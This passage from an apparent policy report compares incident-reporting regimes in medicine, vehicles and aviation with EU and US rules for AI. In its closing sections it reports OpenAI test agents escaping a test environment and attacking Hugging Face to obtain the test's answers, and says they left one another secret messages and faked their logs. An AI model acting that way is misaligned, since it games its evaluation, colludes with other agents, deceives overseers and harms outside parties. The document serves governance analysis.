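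Those three parts are the ones an outsider most needs to understand a software failure. According to Lambert, Tesla redacts all three in virtually every driver-assistance report, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that the report on a New Jersey crash, in which a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, confirmed the system was engaged but was otherwise heavily redacted. Since "engaged" can mean at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, a reader can't tell whether the software steered the car across.

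The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain self-driving crash data. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington largely agreed. The judge found that the narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA hadn't shown such harm from disclosing whether a car was within its design conditions.

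The competitive harm is real, but a buyer would want to compare software versions for the same reason a rival would. The other manufacturers' practice and Tesla's own later conduct both suggest that a company can describe a crash without giving away its technology. In May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, the company released all 17 narratives it had filed about its robotaxis. Most of the crashes weren't the system's fault, so Tesla had been redacting evidence in its own favour. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that at least two happened while a remote operator was apparently driving the car, a type of failure that the crash count alone would not have shown.

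NHTSA can read everything that the public can't, but it may not share confidential parts with state governments, which license drivers and investigate crashes. The limit of three fields applies only to the initial form. When NHTSA asked for further data on eight crashes, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the agency to keep secret everything the company had marked confidential in its answer.

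Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Lambert matches the reports to local news stories by the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash, which Tesla can't redact. This works because police and reporters go to fatal crashes. It would rarely work for an AI system's wrong answer, which usually leaves no public record.

Late reporting has been another problem. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla that it was investigating numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

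### Aviation

Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure. They must file a written report on an accident within ten days. The NTSB publishes its findings, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But accidents are now too rare to reveal most hazards, so aviation relies heavily on two voluntary sources of data.

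#### Confidential reports

Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Anyone who makes or sees a mistake can describe it. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing reports. It sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes many reports in a searchable database.

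The FAA may not penalise people on the basis of reports they file with NASA, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule by accident and reported it to NASA within ten days. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a personal reason to report it. The reports can show why people make mistakes but not how often, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

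#### Pooled flight data

Aircraft also record their speed, altitude and control settings throughout every flight. Many airlines download this data and use software to look for warning signs, such as approaching the runway too fast. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, unless someone committed a crime or acted deliberately.

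Since 2007, airlines have also pooled such data through a system called ASIAS, which the nonprofit MITRE operates. They contribute under agreements that limit what MITRE and the FAA may do with the data, and they share more because of those limits. An airline can compare its own rate of fast approaches with the industry's, but neither it nor the public can see a named competitor's rate.

The arrangement has limits. The FAA's promise doesn't bind civil courts, which have sometimes ordered airlines to hand over employees' safety reports after a crash. The data also helps only if someone acts on it. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed existing records of about 944,000 airline flights to and from the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 85 occasions when a helicopter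 and an airliner had passed less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically, or about 9 in every 100,000 flights.

Counting near misses can also reveal a fault much sooner than counting disasters. Suppose for every badly wrong answer that reaches a policyholder, employees at each of the fifty insurers catch and correct 100 others. Each insurer then has 200 corrections a month in addition to its 2 failures. If an update raises both by half, the failures go from 2 to 3, which could easily be chance. The corrections go from 200 to 300, an increase of 100 / √200, or about 7 standard deviations. An insurer could detect the fault from its own data if it recorded each correction and its employees hadn't just become more cautious.

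### What carries over to AI

The table compares the main American systems.

| System | Who reports, and when | Deadline | Who reads the reports | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, after deaths, serious injuries or, for manufacturers, dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA and manufacturers | Most reports, without names or trade secrets | Misses faults visible only across many patients |
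| Drugs | Drug companies, after serious reactions not on the label | 15 days | FDA and partner companies | Reports without names | Most reactions go unreported |
| Vehicle early warnings | Manufacturers, from claims, complaints and field reports | 60 days after each quarter | NHTSA | Death, injury and property damage claims | The earliest signs are confidential |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Named companies, if the system was in use | 5 days for serious crashes, otherwise monthly | NHTSA | Crash data, often without version or narrative | No mileage |
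| Aviation accidents | Airlines and other operators | Immediate notice | NTSB | Investigation findings | Too rare to reveal most hazards |
| Voluntary aviation data | Aviation workers and airlines, from mistakes and routine flights | None, but 10 days to qualify for a waived penalty | NASA, MITRE, FAA and airlines | Some reports without names; no airline's own flight data | Nobody has to contribute or act |

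*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a similar reporting system for AI. It argues that even perfect safety rules can't prevent every harm, and that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems reports reveal without new powers specific to AI.

That second point helps with the hardest difference between an AI model and a car. A car has one use and everyone recognises a crash, but the same language model may assess claims, write software and answer medical questions, so no single definition of failure fits all its uses. The organisation using the model usually knows what the correct answer was. It therefore makes sense for an insurance regulator to define a reportable error in claims handling and for insurers to report those errors, with copies to the vendor and the developer, as hospitals' reports go to device manufacturers.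 Some harms, such as deaths, are serious enough to report to one authority whatever the model was used for.

Causation is also harder to establish with AI. An employee may ignore a wrong answer, or refuse a valid claim for reasons unrelated to the assistant. NHTSA's solution would work reasonably well here. A company would report serious harm if someone had used the AI system in making the decision, and add the cause later if it found one. Some reports would unfairly suggest the AI was to blame, like the reports of two deaths among people who owned glucose meters. The regulator should therefore label early reports as unconfirmed and publish corrections, rather than wait for proof and lose many useful reports.

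Denominators should be easier to obtain for AI than for cars, because vendors generally count requests anyway. Regulators need these counts to compare vendors. A vendor that reports 150 bad answers in a month from 2 million requests has a lower failure rate (7.5 per 100,000) than one that reports 40 from 200,000 requests (20 per 100,000). A law could require monthly totals by product and model version without exposing anyone's prompts. Deployers would need to supply totals by task, because vendors may not know what a customer uses the model for.

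Frequent updates make the slower timetables unsuitable. In the Claude Code case described earlier, Anthropic made the last of its three faulty changes on April 16, 2026. Under the early-warning rules for cars, a report covering that date would be due on August 29. By then the company might have replaced the product several times. Deadlines of five days for reports of serious harm and a month for totals would be more useful. Each report should identify the exact version and configuration. Anthropic's faults were in the software around the model, so the model's name alone wouldn't have revealed them. The regulator should publish this information, because if vendors could redact it, as Tesla does, customers wouldn't know whether a warning applied to the version they were using.

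The promise not to punish people who report failures will be the hardest part of aviation's system to copy. The FAA can ground an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, so its promise matters a great deal to them. Most AI vendors face no regulator with comparable power over ordinary errors, and they fear customers and competitors more. Airlines also rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, whereas AI companies compete openly on reliability. Vendors therefore have less to gain than airlines from a shared data pool like ASIAS.

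Deployers are more likely to join such a scheme, because they all want to know when an update makes the model worse. The fifty insurers could send monthly counts of their corrections to a neutral body, instead of relying on the vendor to warn them of a sudden rise in corrections. A statute would have to stop vendors from using confidentiality or benchmark clauses against the insurers, and stop regulators from penalising an insurer merely for reporting its own mistakes. It should still require each insurer to correct the claims it got wrong, because protecting insurers from penalties does not help the policyholder whose water damage claim was mishandled.

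## Logging, reporting and data-access duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act covers AI in every industry, whereas American law imposes reporting duties one industry at a time. But the Act's most detailed logging and reporting duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices. For insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An assistant that misreads policies on water damage isn't high-risk, so these duties don't apply to it.

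Suppose instead that the fifty insurers are in the EU and use an AI tool to price health insurance. An integrator built the tool on a developer's language model and sells it under its own name. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name is its "provider", so the integrator is the provider of the tool and the developer is the provider of the model. After an update, the tool quotes higher prices to applicants whose names are common in one ethnic minority than to otherwise identical applicants, which is discrimination that EU law forbids.

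### From the log to the regulator

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. The article has no such list for the integrator's pricing tool. If the integrator logs prices and model versions but not the applications, nobody can use the log to discover that names affected the price.

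Providers must keep these logs "when under their control" (*Obligations of providers and deployers*), and *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Insurers keep them as part of their records under financial-services law, which may require a longer period. Six months is short for an annual policy, because an applicant might not discover an overcharge until renewal.

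Control of the logs depends mainly on the contract and on whether the integrator or the insurer hosts the tool. The Act requires the provider's instructions to describe any mechanism for deployers to collect the logs, but it doesn't expressly give an insurer a copy of logs that the integrator controls. The insurer would have to negotiate for a copy, as it would for any other exported log.

#### What deployers must pass on

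A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. For less serious problems, it need only inform the provider "where relevant". Financial institutions satisfy the general duty to monitor a system by following their sector's governance rules, which may not require them to send anything to the integrator.

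The provider has a broader duty under Article 72 to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. But under the article, this data "may be provided by deployers" or collected from other sources, so the provider must gather it without a matching right to demand all of it from its customers.

This gap matters because discrimination is often detectable only in data combined from many customers. Suppose the update raises prices for the minority applicants by 5% on average, while individual quotes normally vary by about 30% around what an applicant's health would predict. For an insurer with 36 such applicants a month, the standard error is 30 / √36 = 5 percentage points, so the increase is one standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,800 applicants from all fifty insurers, the standard error is 30 / √1,800, or about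 0.7 points, and the increase is about seven standard errors. The integrator could detect it if the insurers' contracts required them to supply comparable figures.

A 2026 amendment to the Act lets deployers use sensitive personal data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but they may not pass that data to anyone else. The insurers therefore couldn't send the integrator a list of applicants' ethnic origins. Each insurer could run the same test itself and share totals that don't identify anyone.

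The integrator also needs information from the developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify the necessary information, technical access and help in a written agreement, but leaves them to negotiate most of its contents. The same 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which gives an integrator a better argument when a large developer refuses to discuss its standard terms.

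#### When the provider must report

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The discriminatory prices would probably meet the last condition, but random overcharging probably wouldn't, even if it affected more people.

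*Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the authority in the country where it occurred as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The 2-day limit might apply if the discrimination affected applicants in several EU countries. The provider can file an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

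This rule depends more on causation than does the American order on automated-vehicle crashes, which requires a company to report because the system was in use. An integrator could argue that it still has no reason to link the prices to its tool. The reference to indirect harm weakens that argument where an employee approved each quote, since the employee's decision doesn't necessarily break the causal link.

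After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This is especially useful for software that changes often, because an engineer trying to understand the fault could otherwise erase the evidence.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them. An equality body could then request documents from the authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the integrator concludes that its tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct the tool and inform deployers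 where applicable. The other insurers could learn of the problem this way, but Article 20 doesn't entitle them to the incident report.

The public gets less data because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These limits protect policyholders' medical details, but they would make it hard for a regulator to keep a large pool of logs and search it years later for faults nobody had suspected. Authorities may still issue warnings, but the Act doesn't require them to publish the incident reports.

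### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of this sequence didn't bind the integrator or the insurers in December 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk, require automatic logs and set most duties of providers and deployers, because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready, according to its preamble. These sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the listed purposes, including the pricing tool, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

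The regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. A website that reproduces the Act gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73, and the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions without a new date began to apply then. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't yet apply. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

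The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading. It lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as enforced since August 2026, and schedules the high-risk rules for 2027 and 2028. In December 2026, the pricing tool's provider therefore probably had no enforceable duty under these articles to monitor the tool or report incidents.

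The exemption for older systems could outlast the postponement. If the integrator sold one copy of the tool before December 2, 2027, it could keep selling the same design to other insurers afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The provider might therefore have no duty to build logs into a tool that an insurer bought in 2029. Frequent updates make this less likely, although the regulation doesn't specify how large a change to a language model must be to count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

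| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logs | Provider of a high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | Postponed to the same dates |
| Report risks and incidents to the provider and authority | Deployer | Postponed to the same dates |
| Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally in force, but probably with no effect until the high-risk rules apply |
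| Keep companies' information confidential | Authorities | In force |
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Model provider | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

Guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2, 2025, but the Commission issued only a draft that September, announced in its consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported after the Omnibus that several member states had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Insurers that sign contracts today have reason to demand logs and incident notices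 directly, because the law won't guarantee them for at least another year.

### General-purpose models

The developer of the model behind the pricing tool may already have to report incidents. Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The report must also cover possible corrective measures.

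The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text published in July 2025, does. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to submit a first report within the following times after learning that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
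| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should include the chain of events, the model involved, the likely cause and any related patterns found during monitoring, such as near misses. The developer should also look for incidents in news reports and research, and tell the companies that build on its model how to report them.

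The Code does not require those companies to report anything, so the developer may never learn of the discriminatory prices unless the integrator reports them voluntarily. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer might also be unable to supply the relevant prompts and answers unless a customer had kept them. The developer's reporting duty therefore doesn't guarantee that it has the evidence a regulator needs.

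OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay. Signing isn't a complete defence, because such codes don't create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the Omnibus preamble.

#### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 91, it can require a model provider to provide its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, including through an API or source code, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

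Such a demand could cover performance telemetry, but the Commission must explain why it needs the information. It could more easily justify asking for incident files and counts of failed safeguards than for every conversation on a developer's servers. It also has to know enough to ask the right question, which some Post Office investigators struggled to do with Horizon's records.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over complete AI systems. The powers cover most systems whose model and software come from the same corporate group, such as an assistant that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to explain a system, and require it to retain data needed to assess compliance. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to obey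 certain orders. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

A retention order, like the American court order to OpenAI, could override a contract's deletion date but couldn't recover an exchange the company had never stored. A national authority, normally the financial supervisor in the case of insurers, would supervise the insurers' pricing tool in this way. The AI Office wouldn't, because the integrator and the model's developer are separate companies.

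#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

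The wording of the law strongly supports this warning. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the results it lists. The Code lists such breaches separately, but it binds only companies that sign it. If an AI agent broke out of a test and an engineer stopped it before it damaged anything, a developer outside the Code could argue that nothing reportable had happened, even if the escape revealed a serious weakness in the developer's controls.

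The Act also focuses on models and systems that companies put on the market. Its preamble suggests that the model rules shouldn't cover purely internal use if that use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer might therefore dispute whether it must report an accident with a model it never released. That argument is weaker if the accident affects outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. But if reporting depends on harm to outsiders, regulators find out only after the controls have failed completely. A duty to report serious escapes from test environments, regardless of the damage, would avoid this problem.

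Under the Code, the five-day limit for a first report starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with poor logs could have more time before the report is due. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Requiring developers to keep traces of agents' actions during tests would reduce the advantage of keeping poor logs.

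### The Data Act and connected products

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives users a more direct right to data than the AI Act. It covers connected products, which collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it, and the digital services they need to perform their functions. Users of a connected product may obtain the data that its manufacturer or another holder has readily available, free of charge and, where relevant, in real time. They can also have it sent to someone else, and contracts cannot take away these rights.

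Suppose a smart leak detector uses AI to decide when to raise an alarm, and it stays silent when a pipe bursts and floods a house. Under the Data Act, the homeowner can request the detector's pressure readings and malfunction records and have them sent to the insurer. The readings may show that the pressure fell for two hours without an alarm. The manufacturer has a stronger case for withholding the model's estimate of the chance of a leak, because the Act's preamble excludes information that complex proprietary software derives from the raw data. The insurer might therefore be unable to find out why the detector failed, even if it could prove the failure.

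Trade secrets don't automatically block access, and labelling a file "proprietary" isn't enough to withhold it. The holder must identify the trade secrets and agree on proportionate safeguards with the user, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the data if they can't agree or the user doesn't follow the safeguards. Even with safeguards in place, it can refuse in exceptional circumstances if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It must give written reasons and notify the authority, and the user can challenge the refusal.

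The Data Act right generally doesn't cover a standalone AI service. A claims assistant on a website isn't a connected product, and it isn't a related service unless it is linked to one. The Act includes virtual assistants only when they interact with such products or services. If a homeowner asks a voice assistant to close a smart water valve, the Act can cover data from that interaction, but it wouldn't cover data from a general question to the same assistant about an insurance policy.

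The Data Act's rules on leaving a cloud service may also help business customers of AI services. Departing customers have a right to export data they supplied or generated through their use of the service, including outputs and metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets. An AI service delivered from shared computing resources could qualify, depending on how it works. An insurer leaving such a service would receive records of its own use, but not the service's failure rates at other insurers.

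The Data Act also makes unfair data-access terms non-binding when one company imposes them on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if it stops a customer from obtaining a copy of data the customer provided or generated. This rule isn't limited to connected products, so it could apply to an AI vendor's standard terms. But the customer must have tried to negotiate the term and failed. An insurer that accepted the terms without objecting would have a weaker case than one that had asked for its logs and kept a record of the vendor's refusal.

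### Testing the duties against real incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether public reports of AI failures showed signs of the monitoring and reporting that these rules call for. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480.

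The researchers used automated keyword searches and details such as how people had discovered each failure. They compared the incidents with nine sets of provisions: two from the AI Act, two from the EU's data-protection law and five from NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. For each provision that applied, they labelled an incident compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

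The study classified 77.1% of the incidents as showing no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. It found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied Article 73. It counted 219 incidents as subject to data-protection law, but public reports contained too little information to classify 92.2% of them. Forty-seven incidents, or 9.8% of the total, failed under at least two of the three frameworks.

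Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of these, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that journalists, users, regulators or others had found. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways, and that incidents they fix quietly rarely enter a public database. A more basic problem is that the researchers counted how an incident was detected as part of the evidence for monitoring, so internally detected incidents were by definition more likely to be rated compliant.

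The figures don't measure how many companies broke the AI Act, because the monitoring and reporting duties weren't in effect when most of the incidents occurred and the sample wasn't limited to high-risk systems. The researchers also hadn't checked their automated labels against experts' judgments. Their most striking figure, that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, concerns a provision that isn't among the nine they list as coded.

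These results can also depend heavily on the sample and the definitions. Mumtaz and colleagues found that 57.5% of their incidents involved some form of recall, suspension or removal. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code a larger set of 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. The studies asked somewhat different questions, but the gap is a reason not to treat either percentage as a general rate for AI failures.

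The study's evidence is much better on what outsiders can see. For most incidents, someone reading the public record couldn't tell whether the company had monitored its system or informed an authority. This will remain true after the high-risk rules take effect if authorities keep every report confidential, because outsiders won't be able to distinguish a company that reported on time from one that never reported. The Commission will receive notice of each incident from national authorities or through its own AI Office. It could publish yearly counts by type of system and harm, which researchers could compare with the incidents covered in the press.

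## US incident-reporting rules for frontier models and proposals to widen them

The EU's AI Act requires AI developers to report serious incidents, but no general federal law in the United States does. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring such reports for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that all three laws define a reportable incident in the same words. The definition is narrow enough that, according to California officials, it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

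### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

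Under both laws, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

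A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

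Ordinary wrong answers fall far below this threshold. If each of the 150 bad answers a month in the invented insurance example cost someone $20,000, the losses would come to $3 million a month and take almost 28 years to reach $1 billion. Even then they wouldn't count, because they wouldn't come from a single incident and misreading a policy isn't on the list of conduct.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
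|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models that they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
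| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Published information | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Frontier developers of any size have the same duty to report, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

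A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires the developer to attach logs. The yearly reports may be even less informative, because almost any detail could identify the company if only one incident qualifies that year.

New York's reporting deadline can start before the developer has confirmed an incident. A detailed customer complaint might start it by giving the developer a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Such complaints are important when a customer uses a model under zero data retention, or through a cloud host that doesn't share prompts with the developer, because the developer may then learn of an incident only from the customer.

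New York's AI oversight office is still small. Spangler reported its first full-time hire in September (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

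California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract required the developer to keep an incident secret, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report the incident to the state.

### Whether deployers may report

Neither law requires a deployer to report unless it also develops a frontier model. Both let "a member of the public" report a critical safety incident, and that phrase presumably includes a company and certainly includes its employees. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review anyone else's.

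The contract limits described earlier would still apply. An insurer that found an AI agent deceiving its developer's monitoring system could generally report what it saw, unless the agent was a preview product with stricter terms. The insurer would have less freedom to share the vendor's confidential explanation of the cause. The usual exception for legally required disclosures wouldn't apply, because the report would be voluntary.

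SB 53 bans some contracts that stop people from reporting, but the ban protects only the developer's employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. Other employees keep California's general whistleblower protections. The act gives customers no right like the one American hospitals have to report faults in their health-record software.

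### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an OpenAI test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The broadcaster KQED reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities.

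At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and this one caused no injuries and limited financial damage. The fourth kind involves deception. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to produce it. This incident arguably did, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and not for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the behaviour must materially increase catastrophic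 risk. The agents had committed a cyberattack without human oversight, as the definition requires, but on a scale far below its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Stronger evidence of deception emerged in late August, after the hearing. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The incident might still not have met the test for catastrophic risk. But the order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a company must report only when it already has the facts a report is supposed to uncover.

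The outside investigation covered only 18 days, starting June 26, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a stronger version of a law it had opposed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the reports are confidential, as they are in the EU.

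### Federal law and the October 2026 measures

Some general federal and state laws apply to AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These duties can also apply to deployers. If an insurer's AI agent exposed policyholders' medical records, the insurer might have to notify them, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms would allow.

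A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. Two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to change this. The bill would set reporting rules, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

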